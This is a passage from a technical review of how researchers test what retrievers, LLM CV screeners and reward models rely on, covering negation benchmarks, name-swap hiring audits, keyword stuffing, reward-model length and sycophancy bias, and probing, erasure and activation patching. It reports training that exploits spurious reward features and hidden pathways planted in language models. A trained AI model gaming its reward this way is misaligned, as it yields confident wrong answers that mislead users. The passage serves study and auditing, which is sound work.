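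The researchers also trained models on NevIR and tested them on ExcluIR, and vice versa. ExcluIR's queries exclude something, as in a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips. Only a model that reads the query and document together also improved on the dataset it wasn't trained on. The others may have learned patterns specific to their training examples rather than how negation works in general.

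Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, tested two current embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Jina v5. They had a language model reverse one claim in each document. For instance, it changed a claim that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into a claim that the count often stays high. This produced about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. The table shows how often each retriever scored the original higher, counting only pairs in which both versions reached its top 1,000.

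| Share of the text changed | BM25 | Qwen3 | Jina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 83.9% | 58.1% | 56.3% |
| Over 25% | 61.4% | 60.5% | 55.2% |
| All pairs | 68.8% | 56.0% | 52.2% |

BM25 doesn't represent meaning, so it can prefer a claim to its edited opposite only because the edit changed the word counts or the length. For example, adding one word makes a document slightly longer, and BM25 gives longer documents slightly lower scores. This could produce a small but consistent preference in the pairs with the smallest edits. Abrishamchian and colleagues' conclusion that BM25 distinguishes a claim from its opposite much better than the embedding models do is therefore misleading.

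Equal scores aren't necessarily a mistake here either, because both versions share the same general topic as their query, and the benchmark counts both as useful evidence for different claims. NevIR avoids this problem by giving each document its own query. The new results do show that these two embedding models' scores barely reflect whether a passage asserts or denies a claim, but this finding needs some caution because the edits weren't always successful. Two people checked a sample of 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in only 58% of cases, while the other put it at 88%.

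### Relevant text on a different topic

A relevant document can be about a different subject from the query, unlike in the examples so far. Someone who asks a chatbot for a workout routine may need different advice at 16 than at 70, and the only clue to their age could be an earlier conversation about retirement. Researchers call this *situational relevance*, meaning that information is relevant if it helps with the person's task, whatever its topic.

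In *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) first checked whether existing benchmarks for personalised chatbots test this. Their measure, Proximity Advantage, is the share of queries for which the relevant past conversations are, on average, more similar to the query than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. A value of 50% means similarity does not help. Three of the four existing benchmarks scored between 91% and 99%, so a system could do well on them by matching topics.

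LUCid contains 1,936 queries, each with a history of up to 500 conversations. To separate the two kinds of relevance, the researchers chose the relevant conversations least similar to the query and the irrelevant ones most similar. Proximity Advantage was 51.2% overall and 22.1% on a hard subset about age, location, and religion or culture.

With histories of 200 conversations, a standard retrieval system found a relevant one in its top ten for 34% of all queries but only 0.8% of the hard ones. Choosing ten conversations at random would find the single relevant one 5% of the time. The system did worse than chance on the hard queries because the benchmark selects against similarity. This confirms that the system was ranking by similarity, but the 0.8% isn't an estimate of how often real users would have this problem.

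The researchers asked language models to choose the best ten of 30 conversations. Random selection would include the relevant one 33% of the time. On the hard queries, Qwen-3.5-27B included it 12.9% of the time. Telling the model to look beyond surface similarity raised this to 34.9%, only slightly above chance.

Retrieval was only part of the difficulty. With no conversation history, four relatively small language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gave suitably personalised answers to 43–47% of the queries. They did so for 49–57% with a full history of 50 conversations, and for 71–80% with only the relevant conversations. They reached about 95% only when the researchers stated the fact about the user outright, so the models often failed to infer it even from the right text.

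## Audits of CV screeners and reward models

For some scoring systems, the designers can say in advance what should count, whereas nobody can list every property that makes a document relevant to a search query. A CV screener's score should depend on experience and skills that suit the job, not on the applicant's name or the page layout. A *reward model* scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to write higher-scoring ones. Its score should depend on whether an answer is correct and useful, not on the answer's length or how strongly it agrees with the user.

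### Swapping names

The oldest audit design comes from field experiments on employers. Researchers send matched applications with different names and compare how often employers call back. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

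In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to fourteen language models. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level job adverts, or 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. A second test compared male and female names on thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs.

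The table shows six of the models. A positive gap favours White or male names.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Pairs where only the White name got a yes | Pairs where only the Black name got a yes | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
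| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer say nothing about the direction of a gap, so the significance test uses only the others. If b pairs favour the White name and c favour the Black name, McNemar's test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. GPT-3.5-turbo gets 185.6 and GPT-oss-120b gets 0.5.

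GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correction for fourteen tests. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. They also report that the race and gender gaps are correlated across models. The correlation is about 0.31 for the thirteen models with figures for both gaps, including GPT-3.5-turbo, and −0.07 when that model is excluded.

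A model can rely on names even when the average gap is near zero. For GPT-oss-120b, changing the name changed the answer in 2,803 pairs (11.7%), but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out. Most of them were probably caused by the names, because the models ran at temperature 0, which should make answers repeatable. An applicant who loses an interview because of their name has the same grounds for complaint whether or not the changes balance out across applicants.

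Auditors can also vary the job advert. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) tested six small models this way, using profiles that stated the candidate's gender or race. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates. In the main gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, so that comparison alone can't separate their effects.

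### Mismatched roles and stuffed keywords

Name tests hold qualifications fixed, so they can't show whether a screener assesses them. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, also tested whether screeners assess qualifications, using thirteen versions of the models that eight AI platforms offered free users in June 2025. Those models are now old, but the test designs still apply.

The mismatch test used three invented CVs, each written for a different job: finance director, HR manager and head of a bank's fraud division. Every model rated each CV from 1 to 100 for all three jobs. These are two models' ratings for the HR job.

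| CV | GPT-4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre team manager at a bank | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Webster measured the share of variation in ratings explained by the match between CV and job, which ranged from 79% for GPT-4o to zero for Grok 3. The measure is slightly unfair because one of the "matched" CVs was deliberately too weak for its job, and three recruiters gave it an average rating of 33. A screener that correctly rated this CV low would score lower on the measure.

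The keyword test used two CVs from service-industry workers with no finance experience applying for the finance director's job. One was plain and well written. The other was full of finance terms that made no sense in context, such as "working capital" in a claim to have overheard conversations about it. Grok 3 gave the keyword-filled CV a mean rating of 92 and the plain one 15. A version of Mistral's Le Chat gave them 89.5 and 10. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated both CVs low, and the keywords made no difference.

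Each model rated each CV only three times, and the two CVs were separate documents, so they may have differed in more than keywords. But a 77-point gap is hard to attribute to anything other than keywords. The rating of 15 also shows that Grok 3 could reject a CV that lacked business vocabulary. Such vocabulary may also be why a finance manager's CV did so well for an HR job.

### Rewriting a CV without changing its facts

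Two people with the same qualifications may write very different CVs. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, tested whether that affects screening. They created 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They then wrote every CV in five forms:

- bullet points, which served as the original
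- bullet points with redundant summary text added
- paragraphs
- prose polished in the style of an AI writing tool
- text with the errors and jumbled order that document conversion can cause.

A program rejected any version that dropped a required fact or added a skill, leaving 505 of 510. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. *Validity* is the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The *flip rate* is the share of 1,000 comparisons in which the result changed when both CVs took another form.

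| System | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

BM25 was the most stable system here, but it did no better than chance at finding the stronger candidate, so its stability is worth little. That stability also comes partly from the test, since the rewritten CVs kept many of the phrases that BM25 matches.

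The flip rates also need careful interpretation. They include changes from a tie to a win, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, whose order can depend on a small change in score. Chen and Xiao don't report how often results changed when the models scored the same CVs twice. On the other hand, they always rewrote both CVs in the same style, so the test doesn't measure what happens when one candidate uses an AI writing tool and another doesn't, as may occur in a real pile of applications. The models are small and no longer recent, so the figures may not hold for current commercial screeners.

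### Passing the name test without assessing qualifications

The toy CV models show what each audit can detect. A is experience and B is the job title keyword. The table adds a rule that accepts everyone. None of the rules uses the applicant's name. A rule passes the first three tests if its output stays the same. It passes the last if it accepts the qualified applicant and rejects an applicant from another field, whose CV has neither A nor B.

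| Rule | Swap the name | Add the keyword to an unqualified CV | Reword the job title on a qualified CV | Compare with a CV from another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B only | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| A AND B | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| A OR B | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Accept everyone | pass | pass | pass | fail |

All five rules pass the name test, but just one, "A only", assesses experience correctly. The mismatch test catches the rule that accepts everyone, but not "B only", because a CV from another field usually lacks the right keywords too. To tell the other four rules apart, an auditor must both add keywords and reword them.

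Grok 3 came close to this in practice. Webster's name test compared 18 names with a version marked "Name Redacted". Grok 3's average ratings for the finance and HR CVs were the same for every group, to one decimal place. An auditor who ran only that test on those CVs would have called it fair. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Webster argues that such rules should also require evidence that a tool can distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

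Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite combination. It ignored the stuffed keywords but rated the underqualified CV 8 to 24 points lower with a name on it than with the name redacted. Some of that difference may be a reaction to the unusual words "Name Redacted", but such a reaction can't explain why the CV lost 8 points with White women's names and 17 to 24 with names from the other five groups.

### Why length is a hard case for reward models

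To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. They then adjust the model until the difference between its two scores, r₁ and r₂, predicts the choice:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A one-point lead in reward score corresponds to a 73% chance of winning. Longer answers often win, so reward models learn to give them higher scores. This is partly justified, because an answer with more relevant facts usually needs more words.

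Suppose each relevant fact takes 20 words to state and the reward model gives one point for every 20 words. An answer with five facts and no padding has 100 words and scores 5. A worse answer with two facts and 80 words of padding has 120 words and scores 6. Subtracting one point for every 20 words removes the reward for padding, but it also removes the reward for facts, so both answers score 0.

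A tester therefore needs an invariance test, which checks that adding padding to an answer does not raise its score, and a directional test, which checks that replacing padding with a relevant fact of the same length does raise it. Both tests are difficult to write. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* that a language model asked only to paraphrase an answer may accidentally change its content.

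### Tests of length and sycophancy

The reWordBench edits change prompts and answers in ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text or code. Srivastava and colleagues reproduced these edits and tested an ordinary reward model, which ranked the better answer first in 80.6% of the original pairs and 60.0% of the edited ones. Random guessing would get 50%.

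In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) sorted existing answers to maths problems into groups by length and compared the groups' average scores. Their own method, CausalRM, gave every group nearly the same average. The averages from three other reward models varied much more and fell for long answers. Long and short solutions may belong to different problems and differ in quality, so this comparison is not a counterfactual test. But it shows that testers shouldn't assume length bias always favours longer answers.

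To test for sycophancy, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, then to 30% of the test answers, both preferred and rejected. The accuracy of an ordinary reward model fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell from 72.3% to 70.6%. The ordinary model had clearly learned to reward the phrase. This result may not carry over to endorsing a user's mistaken opinion, which SWAY measured in language models, because that is a different behaviour from opening with "Sure".

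Length and sycophancy can also be linked. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A developer who penalises length might therefore unintentionally favour sycophantic answers.

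### How removing one bias can expose another

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama-3.2-3B to get high scores from a reward model while subtracting points for every token (word piece) in an answer. They did four training runs at each of three penalty strengths, including zero.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
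| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. It also made the model more confident and less accurate, while its score on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Measured sycophancy did not change significantly, despite the link with length.

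The researchers call it *reward bias substitution* when a repair stops training from exploiting one spurious feature and training exploits another instead. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging. The experiment supports the practical warning better than it supports this explanation, since accuracy fell 15 points while stated confidence rose only 4. Shorter answers may have hurt accuracy in some other way. The result also comes from one small language model and one reward model.

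Substitution can happen without the reward model acquiring a new bias. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for length, 1 for a confident tone and 0.5 for correctness, and a language model can write three answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Score before the repair | Score after removing length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and cautious | yes | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Short and confident | no | 1 | 1 |
| Short and cautious | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

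Under the usual training objective, the best possible language model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where p₀ is the probability before training, R is the score, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.5, the trained model is correct 99% of the time before the repair and 42% of the time after it. The reward for confidence was 1 point throughout, but it had almost no effect while length dominated the score.

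Now suppose the language model never wrote the short, confident, wrong answer. The same repair would then leave every answer correct. The reward model is identical in both cases, so no test of its scores on a fixed set of answers could show which outcome to expect. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this, which holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer. With the reward model, the repair and the test answers held fixed, the repair can succeed, shift the bias or do harm by overcorrecting, depending on the starting language model.

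### Retesting after a repair

The tester therefore has to look at the answers that a language model produces under the repaired reward model, and measure features other than the repaired one. A cheap way to do this is *best-of-n* selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. They distinguish these main outcomes:

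- The repair succeeds if true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes.
- It substitutes one bias for another if another spurious feature changes and quality doesn't rise.
- It overcorrects if quality falls although no other spurious feature changes.

Quality can also rise while another spurious feature changes, and a tester who measures only quality would miss that change. Testers should also check the spread of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect in the formula as halving β. A repair that only stretches or shrinks the scores can therefore change what training produces without changing how the reward model ranks any pair.

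The researchers surveyed 30 published repairs and found that none came with all the evidence needed to show success. Twelve were reported to improve quality under selection or training, but their evaluations did not track a stated set of other features. Quality fell in at least one setting for five repairs, two of them in the researchers' own retests.

One retest shows that an ordinary check for length bias can mislead. A published calibration method reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 over all the answers to a set of prompts. But a reward model only has to choose between answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after calibration, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one. On maths problems, all five models tested favoured longer answers after calibration,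 and the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points for one of them.

Yang and colleagues found that two reward models with similar accuracy on pairs of maths answers had very different effects when used to train a language model. InfoRM, which is designed to filter out irrelevant information, ranked 66.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary reward model. Training on InfoRM's scores lowered the language model's accuracy on maths problems from 66.9% to 48.0%, while training on the ordinary model's scores raised it to 67.8%.

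Applicants can play a similar role for a CV screener, since they adjust their CVs to whatever they think it rewards. If the company stops its matcher from using the job title, it should repeat the rewriting and mismatch tests and try other keywords too.

### Repairs that reduce sensitivity

Some methods don't require naming the spurious feature, which might make substitution less likely. Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, has a language model list the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and edit answers to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to score the better version higher. It also learns to score two answers equally when they are paired with an unrelated question, because neither is useful there and they differ only in irrelevant ways.

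In one comparison, Crome ranked the better answer first more often than an earlier method, RRM, which also adds artificial training pairs.

| Reward model | Original pairs | Edited pairs (reWordBench) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 |

When a stronger language model wrote the edits, Crome outperformed the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change. It was clearly the most accurate of the three, but only slightly less sensitive to irrelevant edits than RRM (last column). Most of its lead on the edited pairs was also present on the original pairs.

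Crome also did well in best-of-n selection. When Crome and the ordinary reward model each chose from 32 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's choice better in 45% of cases and the ordinary model's better in 22%, with the rest tied. This comparison is closer to the evidence that Lamparth and colleagues ask for, although GPT-4 may have its own biases about length or tone.

CausalRM divides the reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. Training pushes information that predicts people's preferences out of the other part. Language models trained on CausalRM's scores reached 74.0% on maths problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained on the ordinary reward model's scores. The researchers checked the final answers against known solutions, so the gain doesn't depend on another model's ratings.

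It is less clear why CausalRM resisted the planted phrase. The phrase predicted the preferred answer in the training data, and nothing in the training objective marks it as spurious, so one would expect it to end up in the part of the model that determines the score. A limit on how much information that part can hold may have kept the phrase out, but a spurious feature that predicts preferences more strongly might still get through. Yang and colleagues tested length and the planted phrase but did not report whether training on CausalRM's scores made language models more confident when they were wrong.

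## Whether a feature encoded inside a model is used

CausalRM is designed to keep irrelevant information out of the part of a reward model that determines the score. To check whether it does, a tester has to look at the *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. Finding a feature in the activations is fairly easy, but showing that the output depends on it takes a different kind of test.

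### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's activations. The tester runs the model on labelled inputs, records the activations h at one layer, and trains the probe on them without changing the model. A linear probe for a yes-or-no feature computes

P(feature present) = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations contain information about the feature.

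The model may still ignore that information. Suppose a CV matcher stores experience and the job title keyword as two activations, h = (A, B), and computes its output as

1 × A + 0 × B

A probe can read B from the second activation with 100% accuracy, but changing B never changes the output. On the company's past data, where A and B always coincide, a probe for B would score 100% even if the model stored only A.

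In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In every training pair, both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the models choose the answer. Probes still identified the tense of other sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for models trained on ordinary pairs and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from the models' initial word embeddings. When those embeddings were random, accuracy fell to 61–63%, still above chance.

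A model can store a feature that its training task never required. The experiment doesn't prove that the model's outputs didn't depend on tense, because it didn't measure how they changed when a sentence's tense was changed.

A probe can also succeed by learning to compute the feature itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task introduced by Hewitt and Liang in which the same kind of probe learns random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its original accuracy is weak evidence about the model. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the feature is absent. Suppose two activations are equal when a CV contains the job title and different when it doesn't, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. No linear probe can reliably detect the title from these activations, but a later layer could by comparing them.

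### Erasing a feature

Erasure tests whether a model uses a feature by removing it from the activations and measuring how much worse the model does its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this test to the language model BERT, removing features from the activations just before it predicts a word. It used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe to predict the feature, removes the directions the probe used from every activation, and repeats until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

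Removing any direction can hurt a model's performance, so the first control removed the same number of random directions. The second gave the model the correct value of the erased feature and retrained the layers after the erasure. If performance recovers, the missing feature can account for the loss.

Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Feature | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commonest label | Words predicted after erasure | Words predicted after removing random directions |
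|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The probe identified phrase starts well, but erasing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy when the input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with less than half a point for erasing random directions. The experiment did not alter earlier layers, which may also use phrase boundaries.

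INLP often removes far more than the feature. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, from the average activation of all other cases to the average for that label. LEACE removes all linear information about the feature while changing the activations as little as possible. The table shows how many words BERT still predicted correctly.

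| Method | Grammatical role erased | Random directions | Detailed part of speech erased | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Removing random directions with INLP reduced BERT's performance more than removing grammatical roles did, so the large drop was not evidence that BERT used grammatical roles. The newer methods do provide evidence that it used them, but the effect is much smaller.

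Precise erasure can still mislead when features are correlated. When the tester knows each input's label z, the formula in *LEACE* (2023) is

x′ = x − Σₓz Σzz⁺ (z − average of z)

where x is the activation, Σₓz is its covariance with the label, and Σzz⁺ is the inverse (or pseudoinverse) of the label's own covariance. This subtracts whatever a linear regression would predict from the label. Take the matcher that multiplies B by zero, and suppose half the applicants in the company's data have both features and half have neither. Both covariances are then 0.25, so erasing the keyword turns (1,1) and (0,0) into the same activation, (0.5, 0.5). The matcher can no longer separate the applicants, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

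The second control would not reveal the mistake. Supplying the keyword again would restore accuracy, because the keyword always equals experience on these data. The tester would conclude that the matcher used the keyword when it used only experience. With equal numbers of all four kinds of CV, the formula would change only the second activation, and the output would stay the same.

An unchanged output can also mislead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may recover a feature after linear erasure. In the example of the two activations that are equal or different, linear erasure would change nothing, so a later layer could still use the title.

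### Activation patching

*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input, usually the other half of a counterfactual pair. The tester runs the model on both inputs and saves the activations. A third run uses the lower-scoring input but takes one saved activation from the higher-scoring one. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

(patched score − lower score) / (higher score − lower score)

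A value of 1 means that this activation was enough to restore the whole difference, and 0 means that it had no effect.

In a model that computes "A AND B", copying the second activation from a run on (1,1) into a run on (1,0) raises the output from 0 to 1. In the matcher that multiplies B by zero, the same patch does not change the output.

The result of a patch can depend on its direction. Suppose two parts of a model each detect a keyword, and either is enough for the model to accept an input. Copying one part's activation from a run with the keyword into a run without it makes the model accept the input. Copying that activation from a run without the keyword into a run with it changes nothing, because the other part still detects the keyword. A tester who patched only in the second direction would miss both parts.

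### Where a retriever computes term matching

Behavioural tests can show that repeating a query's words raises a document's score, but not which parts of the model are responsible. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff, 2024) used patching to find those parts in TAS-B, a small dense retriever. TAS-B has six layers, each with twelve *attention heads*, components that move information between positions in a text.

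Researchers compared a model's runs on two versions of a document, one ending in an added query word such as "snowfall" and the other in the filler word "a". They then copied activations from the query-word run into the filler run.

Four heads, one in each of the first four layers, together restored more than the whole difference in score. Switching them off lowered performance significantly. In the first two layers, the heads mainly linked the added word to earlier occurrences of the same word. In the third and fourth layers, the information moved to a marker at the start of the document, which TAS-B uses to calculate the score.

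This is good evidence about what happens when someone adds a query word to an already relevant document, but weaker evidence about term matching in general. Patching the four heads had almost no effect on the least relevant documents. When the researchers instead replaced every occurrence of a query word with filler and tried to restore the score, they found no important heads. They suggest that the heads amplify existing signs of relevance. They chose the 100 queries, out of about 6,800, whose scores changed most, so the effect may be smaller on ordinary queries.

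### Activations outside their normal range

A patch can combine numbers that never occur together in normal use, and the model may then respond in a way it normally doesn't. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network receives four numbers and has three hidden units, and it answers "class A" if any unit is active. The third unit computes

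ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs from class A produce (1,0,1,0) or (0,1,1,0), and inputs from class B produce (0,0,1,0) or (0,0,1,1). The third unit is 1 for all four, so it doesn't help the network distinguish the classes on these inputs.

A common kind of patch adds the difference between the two class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0,0,1,0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit becomes 0.5. The answer changes to "class A", as intended, but only because of a unit that class A never uses. For the other class B input, the same patch produces the same change in output through the first unit, which class A does use.

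Grant and colleagues found that three common methods all moved activations away from their normal distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, so its size alone doesn't show whether a result is wrong.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to find which successful interventions had relied on them. In a task about whether "he" or "she" comes next, the interventions that relied on the pathways tended to leave activations closer to normal than other successful interventions did.

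A better check limits each later neuron's activation to the range seen on normal inputs and measures how much of the effect remains. This worked well when the planted pathway gave individual neurons abnormal activations, but it was often unreliable when only the combination of activations was abnormal.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one method on a grammar task. That method searched for an effective direction after excluding those most likely to carry the real signal, so the rate may be lower for ordinary patching. The low figures could be underestimates, since the check can miss abnormal combinations of neuron activations.

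### Switching single features off or up

One activation often takes part in representing many features. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to separate them by translating the activations h into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then translating z back into an approximation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises large or numerous non-zero entries. Some versions instead fix how many entries can be active. People usually name an entry after the texts that activate it most, but this doesn't show how the entry affects the output.

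To test whether the model uses a feature, a tester sets the feature's entry to zero (*ablation*) or adds an amount α to it (*steering*), converts the list back into activations and runs the rest of the model. The tester should compare the output with that of a run that uses the unedited reconstruction ĥ, because ĥ differs from the original activations h and this difference alone can change the output.

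Ablating an entry that is already zero has no effect, so an ablation's result depends on the inputs tested. Steering can produce a response that never occurs in normal use. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15.

### Word-like features in dense retrievers

In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of three retrievers, using ordinary web text and no relevance judgments. Each SAE had 32,768 entries, 16 of which were active for each word or word piece. The researchers then treated the entries as words and ranked documents with BM25, the classic word-matching formula. The table shows the average nDCG@10 on BEIR, a collection of 15 retrieval datasets.

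| Model | Its own score | BM25 on its SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without retrieval training | not reported | 0.245 |

The small gain for Nomic may come from tuning, since the researchers adjusted BM25's settings for these results. Tuning is less likely to explain the gain for Contriever, whose Recall@10 rose from 2.1% to 41.4% on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to be hard for single embeddings.

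Gemini 3 Pro classified about a third of the features as responding to particular words, such as "bridge". A tenth responded to narrow ideas, such as buying, and the rest to broad topics, such as archaeology.

Contriever's activations therefore contain information that its own score uses poorly, if at all. The new ranking doesn't show which of these features the original score relies on. To find out whether it relies on the "bridge" feature, a tester would have to switch that feature off, recalculate Contriever's own embedding and see whether its scores for documents about bridges change.

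### SHAP scores and the effect of steering

Steering thousands of features takes time, which attribution scores could save if they predicted the results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested whether they do, using GPT-2 Small and film reviews. The researchers trained a linear probe on the reviews' SAE features to predict whether each review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

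The size of a feature's average SHAP score had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the steering effect. With 116 features, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.08 to 0.42, so the relationship is probably real but too weak to predict the effect of any one feature. The signed scores had a correlation of −0.054 with the direction of the effect, which is indistinguishable from zero. The probe's raw weights predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.410.

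SHAP gave similar results when the probe was a small neural network (0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, the latter not significant). On that probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between methods was not evidence that they predicted GPT-2's behaviour.

For the linear probe, much of the failure on direction probably comes from averaging. A feature's average SHAP score there equals

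weight × (average activation in the test reviews − average activation in the background reviews)

Both sets of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so they differ mostly by chance. A feature with a weight of 2 that averages 0.50 in one set and 0.52 in the other gets a score of −0.04, even though increasing it raises the probe's output. Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem but did only slightly better. Among active features, these scores had a correlation with the direction of the ablation effect of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network.

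The other likely cause is that SHAP explained the probe, while steering changed GPT-2. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so these scores were correct for the probe. But a probe can use information that GPT-2 stores but doesn't use, just as a probe could read the keyword in the matcher that multiplies it by zero.

An explanation such as "accepted because the experience feature was active" needs two tests. The first is to add and remove experience in real CVs and check that the feature responds. The second is to switch the feature off and check that the match score falls. If the score changes when experience is edited in the text but not when the feature is switched off, the model may be getting the same information from somewhere else.

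## Whether a model's own explanation names what influenced it

Switching features off requires access to a model's activations, which most users don't have. Language models can also give reasons in words. Many write step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and *reasoning models* have extra training to do this at length. A chain of thought may leave out something that affected the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it.

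### Counting how often the reasoning mentions a cue

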